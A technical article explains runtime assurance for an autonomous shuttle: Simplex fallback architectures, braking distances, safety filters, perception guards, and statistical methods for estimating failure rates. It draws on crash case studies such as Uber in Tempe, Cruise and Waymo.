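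Ferreira and colleagues saw substantial promise in combining monitors, and the runway experiment partly supports this. Together, the three monitors caught 48% of errors, close to the 51% expected if they had caught errors independently. However, their false alarms also added up. Combining monitors will be worthwhile once each one is precise enough by itself, which the 2026 results suggest is still some way off.

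Ferreira and colleagues also recommended using the system's hazard analysis to decide which errors matter. A car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck may still keep a safe distance. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, who give this example, built a monitor that predicts danger to the whole system instead of errors in the component. They tested it in simulation on an aircraft that taxis by camera and must stay within 5 metres of the centreline, and on a car that keeps to its lane. For the aircraft, the monitor forecasts

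$$y = |\text{distance from the centreline}| - 5$$

in metres, and a violation occurs when $y$ reaches zero. It uses the recent values of $y$, the network's outputs and conditions such as cloud cover. It forecasts a range of possible values and acts on the pessimistic end of that range. The best of four forecasting models predicted imminent violations accurately enough, and fast enough, for Sharifi and colleagues to judge the method effective. It also needs no access to the network's internals, which helps when a supplier keeps them secret.

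This method suits the aircraft because satellite positioning can measure its true distance from the centreline without the camera. The shuttle's equivalent would be the distance to the nearest person minus the stopping distance, which it cannot calculate for somebody it has not detected. A laser scanner could measure the distance to the nearest solid object instead, but that object could be a litter bin or parked car beside the route.

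## Switching to a safe fallback

When a monitor raises an alarm, the shuttle needs a safer way to drive, or at least a way to stop. Runtime assurance combines a monitor, a switch and a fallback to keep a system safe even though its main controller is unproven. The fallback is a simpler way of operating that takes over when the main controller can no longer be trusted.

The best-known arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered. A capable but unproven controller normally runs the system, with a second controller as backup that is simple enough for engineers to analyse and trust. A monitor checks the system's state many times a second and switches to the trusted controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers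 first used the architecture to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems.

The trusted controller can be slow or clumsy because it only has to bring the system back to safety. If it can do so from every point at which the monitor might switch, the system stays safe whatever the unproven controller does. Engineers have to prove that the monitor, the switch and the trusted controller work, but they don't have to prove anything about the learned part. Zheng and colleagues use Simplex this way for systems that contain large AI models. They get the alarm thresholds from testing and the constraints that the monitor enforces from verification.

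### The shuttle's switching distance

On the shuttle, the trusted controller can be a small program that applies the brakes. The monitor then has to switch while the person is at least this far away:

$$D = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t$ is the time needed to detect the problem and switch, and $a$ is the deceleration. In the illustrative example, the shuttle travels at 5 m/s, takes 0.5 seconds to detect the problem and switch, and brakes at 2.5 m/s². It covers 2.5 metres before the brakes act and 5 metres while braking, so it needs 7.5 metres to stop.

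The distance is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Situation | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s, as above | 7.5 m |
| the monitor waits 0.2 s longer, for a third alarm in a row | 8.5 m |
| wet leaves halve the braking | 12.5 m |
| top speed of 25 km/h, dry road | 13.1 m |

The formula also gives the maximum speed for a given stopping distance. If a pedestrian could step out from behind a parked van 3 metres ahead, the shuttle has to pass the van at no more than about 10 km/h.

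A late switch still helps. If the monitor first reacts at 5 metres instead of 7.5, the shuttle hits the person at about 3.5 m/s, with half the energy it would have at 5 m/s without braking.

### Finding the recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the trusted controller can bring the system to safety without passing through an unsafe state. For the shuttle and a stationary person, a state consists of a speed and a distance, and the formula gives the region's boundary, but finding the boundary takes more work for most systems.

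Consider a toy model of a pole that a motor keeps upright. Let $x$ be how far the pole leans and $u$ the motor's push, which cannot exceed 1 in either direction:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x + u$$

The further the pole leans, the faster it falls. Once the lean $x$ exceeds 1 in either direction, even a full push cannot bring it back, so the recoverable region is $|x| < 1$. Suppose the trusted controller pushes against the lean with $u = -2x$, up to the motor's limit.

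A Lyapunov function gives a way to prove this without simulating every case. It is a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing while the trusted controller is in charge, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. For the pole, $V = x^2$ works:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = 2x(x+u) = \begin{cases} -2x^2 & \text{if } 0 < |x| \le \tfrac12 \\ -2|x|\,(1-|x|) & \text{if } \tfrac12 < |x| < 1 \end{cases}$$

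Both expressions are negative, so a pole that starts inside the region returns to upright. An engineer who analysed only the range where the motor stays below its limit would prove recovery for just half the region. That would be safe, but the monitor would switch to the fallback much earlier than necessary.

The monitor also has to allow for what the unproven controller might do before the next check. If the controller pushes the wrong way at full strength for 0.1 time units, a lean of $x$ grows to $(x+1)e^{0.1} - 1$. To keep this below 1, the monitor has to switch once the lean reaches about 0.8.

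Reachability analysis takes a set of possible states and calculates every state that could follow. Suppose the shuttle's speed is between 4.8 and 5.2 m/s and its braking is between 2.0 and 2.5 m/s². With the same 0.5-second delay, it will stop between 7.0 and 9.4 metres ahead. Only a person at least 9.4 metres away is certain to be safe, so the 7.5 metres in the example leaves no margin for uncertainty.

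For systems with curved motion, software usually encloses the reachable states in simpler shapes. Each enclosure includes some states that the system cannot reach, and this excess accumulates from step to step. Calculating tight enclosures is slow, so engineers mostly do it in advance and store the result.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two working systems on this pattern. In each, a hypervisor divided one computer into two isolated virtual machines, or domains. The "rich" domain ran Linux and the neural network. The "safe" domain ran the monitor and the trusted controller, and only it could move the motors. A crash or cyberattack in the rich domain could therefore corrupt the network's commands but could not bypass the monitor.

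The first system was a pendulum that a motor balances upright by swinging a horizontal arm. Its state $\mathbf{x}$ consists of two angles and their speeds. Nesti and colleagues used a Lyapunov function to find an ellipsoid inside the recoverable region, described by

$$\mathbf{x}^T P\, \mathbf{x} < 1$$

where $P$ is a fixed matrix. The monitor calculated the left-hand side every 2 milliseconds and switched to the trusted controller when it reached 1. It also checked that the network's commands were arriving on time. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control, and the trusted controller brought the pole back.

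A full cycle through both domains took up to 3.98 milliseconds in 10,000 measurements, just under the limit of 4. The monitor left out the look-ahead step that the toy example needed. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires this step, but they relied instead on the ellipsoid being smaller than the true region, and the problem that the step prevents never occurred in their experiments.

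The second system was a rover that drove itself along a corridor about 20 metres long. Its monitor had no learned component and used only distances measured by laser. As an obstacle came closer, the monitor limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued the stop command within the laser's 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor capped them and the rover finished the course.

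These demonstrations covered only a few runs, so they don't establish a failure rate. They do show that both domains fit on one small computer and that isolation adds little delay, with more than 99% of test messages making the round trip in 10 microseconds or less. The rover's safe domain still ran a stripped-down Linux, which is far more software than anyone could verify completely.

### Choosing among several trusted controllers

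With only one trusted controller, the monitor must switch to it at the edge of the region from which it can recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) enlarges the usable region by keeping several trusted controllers ready. The unproven controller may continue as long as at least one trusted controller could recover from the predicted next state. During a recovery, the system can also change to a faster trusted controller once the state is inside that controller's region.

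One test of this approach used a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. One trusted controller drove at up to 1 m/s and could recover from more situations, while the other drove at up to 1.5 m/s and recovered faster. Reachability analysis took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop, but the robot then needed an average of 0.03 milliseconds for each decision.

In 1,000 simulated runs of each arrangement, a fault reversed the robot's steering for three seconds. With both controllers available, the monitor could wait until the robot was an average of 0.44 metres off its path, slightly further than the 0.41 and 0.39 metres for the controllers alone. The robot stayed within 1 metre of its path in every run.

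The real robot did much worse at first because the mathematical model left out its wheel slip and motor delay. When the monitor's look-ahead was one control step (0.05 seconds), the robot strayed as far as 11 metres. A look-ahead of 0.5 seconds kept it within 1 metre in all 86 interventions with a single trusted controller, but 3 of 43 interventions with both controllers exceeded that limit. Only a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds kept every arrangement within bounds, with a maximum error below 0.7 metres.

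The proof held for the model, but the engineers found the margin for the real robot by trial. The more elaborate arrangement also needed the larger margin. For the shuttle, a second trusted controller is probably worth adding only if it can do something the brakes cannot, such as steer to the kerb.

### Altering a command instead of replacing it

Switching replaces the unproven controller completely, even if its command was only slightly wrong. A safety filter changes the command as little as possible. In a common form, engineers define a function $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. At every step, the filter solves

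$$\min_u \; (u - u_{\text{proposed}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

The constraint limits how fast the system can approach the boundary, and the limit tightens as the system gets closer. The constant $\gamma$ sets how cautious the filter is.

For the shuttle, let $h = d - v^2/(2a)$, the distance to an obstacle minus the braking distance, and ignore the switching delay for simplicity. If $u$ is the shuttle's acceleration, the constraint becomes

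$$u \le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right)$$

If $\gamma = 0.4$ per second and the planner wrongly proposes to hold a speed of 5 m/s, the filter changes nothing at 20 metres. If the shuttle were still at that speed at 15 metres, the filter would brake gently at 0.5 m/s², and at 10 metres it would brake at 1.5 m/s². A switch would do nothing until 7.5 metres and then brake at the full 2.5 m/s², so passengers would prefer the filter's more gradual braking.

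But if someone steps out 3 metres ahead, the constraint requires 2.9 m/s², which is more than the brakes can provide, so the problem has no solution. Jäger and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of filters. For complicated vehicles, the calculation may also not always finish within the control period, and finding a suitable $h$ is still an open problem for many systems. Jäger and colleagues favour switching when computing power is limited.

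Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands, with more weight on the trusted one as danger increases. This gives smooth control, but the commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around a pedestrian and the other steers right, averaging their commands can send the vehicle straight at the pedestrian.

### Repeated switching

Two controllers that are each stable can become unstable when a system alternates between them. Suppose a vehicle has a position error $p$ and a heading error $q$. In one step, controller A removes the heading error but leaves a position error twice as large, and controller B does the reverse:

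$$A: (p, q) \to (2q,\, 0), \qquad B: (p, q) \to (0,\, 2p)$$

Either controller alone brings any error to zero within two steps. But if the vehicle alternates between them, starting with B, an error of $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0, 2)$, then $(4, 0)$, then $(0, 8)$.

Rapid switching wears out brakes and motors even when it doesn't cause instability. A shuttle with a switching distance of 7.5 metres could brake and release several times a second as the measured distance fluctuates around that value.

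The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a stricter condition for switching back than for switching away. On Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, the trusted controller took over when the index reached 1 and kept control until it fell below 0.1. Designers can also require the trusted controller to stay in charge for a minimum time. They should delay only the switch back, because delaying the switch to the trusted controller uses up stopping distance. The shuttle, for example, might wait until the road has been clear for three seconds before moving off again.

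### The F-16's ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force began fitting an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to its F-16 fighters in 2014. The unproven controller here is the pilot, who may black out in a hard turn or lose track of the ground. The system compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a stored terrain map. If the pilot has not acted by the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control.

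In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during combat training over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. By the early 2020s, it had saved more than ten pilots.

The designers of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system ranked their requirements: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, and only then avoid collisions. If the system had often interrupted low flying, annoyed pilots would have turned it off. Switching at the last moment avoids most needless interventions, and it is feasible because engineers know precisely how an F-16 pulls out of a dive.

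The F-16 also has an easier perception problem than the shuttle. Mountains don't move, so once the system knows the aircraft's position, it can look them up on a map without a camera or a learned component. The shuttle has to detect pedestrians, who are not on any map.

### The guard's own perception

The main objection to runtime assurance on a road is that the braking program still depends on something, usually a learned detector, to find a person on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that several proposed safety functions for cars do not solve this problem, because they check only the planned movement and rely on the main system's perception of the road.

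One approach is to give the guard a different sensor and an easier task. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) surveyed fatal crashes and found that the recurring fault was failing to detect that an obstacle was there. A vehicle can avoid an obstacle without identifying it, so the paper's guard uses a laser scanner and a conventional geometric algorithm that groups the laser's measurements into solid objects.

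Because nobody trained the algorithm, they could analyse when it works. Under stated conditions, it always detects an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the scanner and the algorithm's settings. With invented values of $k = 0.02$ and $b = 0.1$ metres, the guard would be certain to detect a standing adult 1.7 metres tall at 80 metres. For someone lying in the road, 0.25 metres high, the guaranteed range is only 7.5 metres. A shuttle travelling at 5 m/s could just stop in time, so the person lying down sets the speed limit.

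*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tested such a guard in a driving simulator, with an obstacle that the learned system had missed. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it in all ten runs without the guard and in none with it. But when the obstacle was in the next lane, where it was harmless, the guard stopped the car in nine of ten runs.

They then let the guard use the learned system's estimate of the lane markings, so that it could respond more mildly to obstacles outside the car's lane. With this change, the car completed seven of ten runs. They argue that the change preserves the guarantee against missed obstacles because lane detection does not depend on obstacle detection.

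That independence concerns the flow of data in the software. Both results come from the same network and the same sensors, so low sun could spoil both at once. Their own analysis shows what happens then. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the chances that a lane fault and an obstacle fault lead to an unsafe action without a guard, and $f_3$ the chance that the lane fault misleads the guard. If both faults are present, the chance of an unsafe action is

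$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$$

compared with $f_1$ for a guard that ignores lane information. Bansal and colleagues call the increase marginal, but it depends on the numbers. With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the chance rises from 20% to 56%.

More seriously for the shuttle, the guarantee assumes that obstacles stand still or move away. The shuttle needs 2.5 seconds to detect, switch and stop. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 3.5 metres. To avoid hitting anyone who might step out, the guard would have to brake for everybody within 3.5 metres of the shuttle's path, which on a town street includes most people on the pavement. To brake less often, it would have to predict who will cross, which means relying on learned perception again.

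### Narrower conditions and more layers

Engineers can also make the guard's task easier by limiting where and how the system operates. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the operational design domain into "micro-ODDs", each with its own guard. In slow traffic, a forward radar with emergency braking might be enough. On a fast road, a guard that looks further ahead and reduces speed would be better. A separate detector would choose the guard, and engineers would have to assure it too, though its task seems simpler than recognising people.

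This option suits the shuttle well because its route is fixed. The team could mark the narrow streets on the map and limit the speed there to 2 m/s. The shuttle would then need only 1.8 metres to stop, and a pedestrian could walk about the same distance before it did, so the guard could ignore most of the pavement. Passengers would have a slower ride.

Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend defence in depth, modelled on nuclear power plants. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if the plant drifts towards the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system is the last resort. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target. Shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, so the limitation system is there to make them rare.

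The shuttle could copy this with a learned planner, a second learned system that slows the shuttle when its confidence is low, and the laser guard. With the numbers used so far, the two detectors and the monitor miss 5.1 people per million encounters. The target allows one failure per million, and the rest of the shuttle uses up 0.3 of that, so the guard would have to save about 86% of the people whom everything else missed. That is far easier than missing only one in 1.4 million, although some of those people will be hard to save because they step out from behind vans.

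I find none of these replies removes the objection completely.

 Together they reduce how much the shuttle depends on learned perception, mostly for people who are standing still or lying in the road.

A guard also protects only against the problems it checks for. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. With a Simplex guard that watched for collisions, 44% of missions succeeded, the same as with no guard. With a monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission, 73% succeeded. The shuttle's guard would likewise not stop the shuttle from entering a closed street if it was driving carefully.

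### The Uber crash in Tempe

The car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a fallback, but Uber had disabled it. The NTSB's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the protection failed.

The Volvo came from the factory with automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system turned off whenever it was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for resolving conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its braking system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The difference is large, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo had an interest in the result.

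Uber's software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept losing the pedestrian's direction of travel. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to suppress braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to act. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

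After the delay, the software calculated that braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision. Its design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact, so it planned a gentle slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

That left the operator as the only effective fallback. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking system active and let its own software brake hard to make a collision less severe.

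The shuttle's team will face the same temptation, since its monitor could raise 36 false alarms an hour. A one-second delay would reduce needless stops but increase the switching distance from 7.5 to 12.5 metres. Slowing down at the first alarm and stopping only if it persists would be a better compromise, because the shuttle would lose speed during the check.

### When stopping is unsafe

A minimal-risk manoeuvre brings a vehicle to the safest condition it can reach when it cannot continue normally. Stopping in the lane is the simplest version and needs little more than working brakes. Pulling over to the kerb is often safer for everyone else, but it requires steering and a reliable view of the road beside the vehicle.

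Hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind, but the count does not show how many followed sudden braking. A stationary vehicle can also endanger people elsewhere by getting in the way of emergency responders. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of reports of robotaxis obstructing responders in San Francisco.

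Moving to a safer place can be worse than stopping. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Its software had not recognised that she was underneath, and the fallback had the same perception problem as the main system.

The shuttle's team therefore has to choose a fallback for each part of the route. On most streets, the shuttle can stop in its lane. On the level crossing, it should keep moving slowly until it clears the tracks. If someone is standing in its path there, neither stopping nor continuing is safe, so the monitor should hold the shuttle before the crossing until there is room for it on the far side.

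## Estimating the failure rate from tests and field data

The shuttle's estimated failure rate now just meets its target. Together, the two detectors, the monitor and the laser guard miss about 0.7 people per million encounters, and the rest of the shuttle adds 0.3. But most of those numbers are assumptions, and the real fleet could do far worse. The most direct check is to run the shuttles and count how often they fail to brake.

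### How much failure-free driving is enough

Suppose failures happen independently of one another at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of driving $T$ hours without a failure is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. The team wants to claim fewer than one failure per million hours with 95% confidence. It therefore needs a test so long that a shuttle with a rate of $10^{-6}$ would get through it without a failure only 5% of the time:

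$$e^{-10^{-6}\,T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{10^{-6}} \approx 3.0 \text{ million hours}$$

In the illustrative example, 100 shuttles running 12 hours a day cover 438,000 hours a year, so the test takes 6.8 years. After $T$ hours without a failure, the same calculation puts the rate below about $3/T$ with 95% confidence. A year without a failure would therefore show only that the rate is below about seven failures per million hours, at that confidence level.

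A single failure lengthens the test. The probability of at most one failure is $e^{-\lambda T}(1+\lambda T)$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda T$ is 4.74, so the total test time rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 10.8 years. With two failures, it rises to 6.3 million hours.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that confidence in this classical sense describes how hard the test is for a bad system to pass. The 95% is therefore not the probability that the shuttle is good enough.

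The test is also hard to pass unless the shuttle is much safer than the target requires. A shuttle exactly on target would fail to brake for real people in the road three times on average during the 3 million hours. A shuttle ten times better than the target would still have a 26% chance of at least one failure.

### Ultra-high reliability

The same formula requires 3 billion hours for a rate of one failure per billion hours, the figure for catastrophic conditions in aviation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years to accumulate that many. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier researchers called such requirements "ultra-high reliability" and concluded that testing alone cannot establish them in a feasible time.

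Road deaths are rare enough to cause the same difficulty. US drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The RAND Corporation calculated in a widely cited study that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher.

Judging safety by counting events more frequent than failures can be misleading. Companies that test driverless cars record disengagements, in which a human driver takes over, and these often become rarer as testing goes on. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn against taking this trend as evidence that the cars are getting safer. As the software improves, test drivers come to trust it and pay less attention, so they may fail to take over when they should. A company judged on its disengagements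 also has a reason to reduce them without improving its cars. Disengagements are still useful for planning tests.

The team can get by with less driving if it brings in other evidence, but every kind adds an assumption.

### Using what the team knew before the test

A Bayesian calculation starts from the team's beliefs before the test and updates them with the results. It gives the probability that the failure rate is below the target, which is what most people want to know. But it normally needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on details of this distribution that nobody can justify.

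In conservative Bayesian inference, the team states only a partial belief, for example that it is 90% confident the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal $\varepsilon$. Infinitely many distributions fit this belief, and the method uses whichever gives the lowest confidence in the final claim.

If the test produces no failures, that worst distribution is simple. It puts 90% of the probability exactly at $\varepsilon$, the highest rate the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above the claimed limit $p$, because a system that is only slightly too bad is the hardest to expose. With prior confidence $\theta$ and $n$ failure-free hours or miles,

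$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\theta\, e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta\, e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)\, e^{-pn}}$$

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{19\,(1-\theta)}{\theta}$$

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the RAND problem. The claim is that a driverless car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, and the engineering goal is a rate 100 times lower. To support the claim, an assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. An assessor who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

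If the shuttle's goal is one failure per 100 million hours, 90% prior confidence that it meets the goal shortens the test from 3 million hours to about 755,000, or 1.7 years. Prior confidence of 50% shortens it only to 2.97 million hours.

The method therefore helps only if the team has evidence for its 90% figure and didn't choose it just to make the test practical. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the figure on the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults after long use. The shuttle's team might have such a record for simple braking programs, perhaps supported by formal proofs, but it has little comparable evidence for learned detectors.

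A strong prior belief also increases the number of hours needed after a failure. Suppose the team adds that every shuttle fails at least once per 100 billion hours on average, because tyres burst and brakes seize. If one failure occurs, it looks like strong evidence of a bad shuttle, because good shuttles are nearly perfect in the worst distribution. The total hours needed rise from 755,000 to about 12 million, well over twice the classical figure for one failure.

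Both the classical and the Bayesian calculations treat each hour as an independent trial. A hundred shuttles on one route in a dry summer all meet the same easy conditions, so 100 hours of their driving are weaker evidence of reliability than 100 independent hours. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) extend the conservative method to assessors who doubt independence. For such an assessor, a long run without failures could also mean that an unreliable system has had a long spell of easy conditions. Salako and Zhao find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can become less confident as failure-free tests accumulate.

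### Simulating rare dangerous situations

Most driving hours teach the team very little, because the road is clear or the pedestrian is easy to see. A simulator can present difficult situations far more often than a street does, and the team can then correct for the exaggeration. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let $r(x)$ be the chance that the shuttle fails in situation $x$, $f(x)$ how often the situation occurs on the road, and $g(x)$ how often it occurs in the simulator. The failure rate per encounter is

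$$\sum_x f(x)\, r(x) = \sum_x g(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\, r(x)$$

so the team counts each simulated failure with the weight $f(x)/g(x)$.

As an invented example, suppose that in one encounter in 10,000 a pedestrian steps out from behind a van with a low sun behind them, and the shuttle fails in one such case in 200. That contributes one failure per 2 million encounters. A simulator that copied the street exactly would need about 20 million encounters to produce ten of these failures. If half of all simulated encounters are of this kind, it needs only 4,000. Each failure then has a weight of $0.0001/0.5$, or one in 5,000, and the estimate comes out the same:

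$$\frac{10}{4{,}000} \times \frac{1}{5{,}000} = \frac{1}{2{,}000{,}000}$$

This method greatly reduces the testing needed, but the estimate is accurate only if the simulator matches the road. If the situation occurs in one encounter in 2,000 rather than the assumed one in 10,000, its true contribution to the failure rate is five times the estimate. Simulated glare must also make the detector fail as often as real glare does. The estimate leaves out any situation that nobody put into the simulator, even one that often causes deaths.

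Pan, Zhang and colleagues, who inject errors into a simulated car, report that doubts remain about how well simulated scenes represent real driving. They use information from road tests to make the injected errors more realistic. The shuttle's team could do something similar by checking whether the simulator correctly predicts the detector's common errors. Success would be encouraging, but it would be little evidence that the simulator also predicts the rare errors the team needed it for.

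Computing power is no longer the main limit on simulated testing. Zhao and colleagues report that the robotaxi company Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, about 500 times as many as it had driven on public roads.

### Testing each channel separately

Either of the shuttle's two detectors can trigger the brakes, so they form two channels. The team would need very little driving if it could test them separately and multiply their miss rates. Showing that one detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, which 100 shuttles would accumulate in less than three days. Two such results would appear to support a joint miss rate of one in a million.

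Multiplying the detectors' failure rates assumes that they fail independently, which is unlikely. Measuring how often they fail together would take several million encounters, so it would not reduce the amount of testing needed.

The laser guard looks more promising, since it only has to save about 86% of the people whom the detectors and the monitor miss. If it saved 20 out of 20, the team could claim that rate with 95% confidence, because $0.86^{20}$ is just under 0.05. But such misses occur only about five times per million encounters, so waiting for 20 of them would take nearly 4 million driving hours, more than testing the whole shuttle would take.

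The team would have to stage the cases on a test track or in a simulator and assume that they resemble the real ones. Zhao, Robu and colleagues point out that a safety subsystem's chance of success depends on which demands the learned part passes to it. A guard that stops for every mannequin on a track may stop less reliably for the people a real detector misses. If retraining changes whom the detector misses, the guard's test results may no longer apply, even though the guard is unchanged.

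### Logs that do not say what kind of failure occurred

These calculations also need an accurate count of failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a driverless car's monitor, which allows a planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous movement (a missed alarm). In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one set of conditions, such as dry daytime driving at city junctions. Two are false alarms, two are missed alarms and the rest are correct.

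Sorting the monitor's decisions into correct and incorrect ones takes work. If the monitor allows a movement, engineers can watch what happens next. If it intervenes, they have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, because a safe outcome does not show that it had to intervene.

Suppose the log records only "four failures". A cautious assessor might expect this to matter little, since conservative Bayesian inference already assumes the worst. Salako and Muhammad show that it can matter a great deal. Let $p$ be the probability of a false alarm and $q$ that of a missed alarm. The probability of the observed record is proportional to

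$$(p+q)^4\,(1-p-q)^{49{,}996} \qquad \text{or} \qquad p^2 q^2\,(1-p-q)^{49{,}996}$$

where the expression on the left is for the bare log and the one on the right is for the detailed log. Now imagine a good monitor that never misses a danger, so that $q = 0$. It could have produced "four failures", but it could not have produced two missed alarms. The detailed log rules this monitor out, and the bare log does not.

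The paper's theorems allow a calculation from an assessor's beliefs, which are invented here. Before seeing the log, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor's error rate is at most 1 in 10,000 decisions, and certain that it is at least 1 in 100,000. The claim to support is that the rate is at most 3 in 10,000.

| What the log records | Further belief about the two kinds of failure | Lowest confidence in the claim |
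|---|---|---|
| four failures, kind unknown | none | 96% |
| two of each kind | none, so a good monitor may never make one kind | 0% |
| two of each kind | each kind occurs at least 5 times in a million | 96% |
| four of one kind | each kind occurs at least 5 times in a million | 2% |

If all four failures were of one kind, the assessor could justify only 2% confidence in the claim, even with the helpful further belief, although the log alone appears to support 96%. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible split of the failures by kind and using the lowest result.

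The 0% looks extreme, and it comes from allowing beliefs that few engineers would hold. It no longer applies once the assessor can show, for example from experience with similar classifiers, that neither kind of failure is extremely rare. The two kinds of log lead to the same answer when there have been no failures, but after even one failure the detailed analysis can require a thousand times as much further failure-free operation as the bare one.

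The shuttle's team should record whether each failure was a needless stop or a missed person, along with the conditions and the software version. This takes little effort, and a single total would mostly count needless stops because they are so much more common.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published the largest driverless record of any company. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It calculates that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance, or roughly 183 instead of 1,024.

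The second number, the human crash rate, is an estimate, and most of the effort goes into making the comparison fair. Waymo takes human crashes from police records and human mileage from government data for the same areas, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Human crash rates vary widely by location, with a benchmark of 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would nearly halve the human rate and make Waymo look worse than it is.

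The most debatable step is the correction for crashes that people never report. Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury, but US regulators estimate that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%. Waymo applies no such correction to crashes in which an airbag deployed, and these also show an 82% reduction, so underreporting cannot explain most of the difference. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

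Waymo has an interest in the result, so outside checks are valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, carried out a check for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. They read the descriptions of driverless-car incidents up to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, which avoided the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars without a driver had 64 such reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The reduction for injury crashes was 81%.

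Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure comes from only two crashes.

Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The severity of seven crashes was also unknown. As a rough test, if we count all seven as injury crashes and assume that the empty cars had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, Waymo's rate would still be about 60% below the human one, rather than 81% below.

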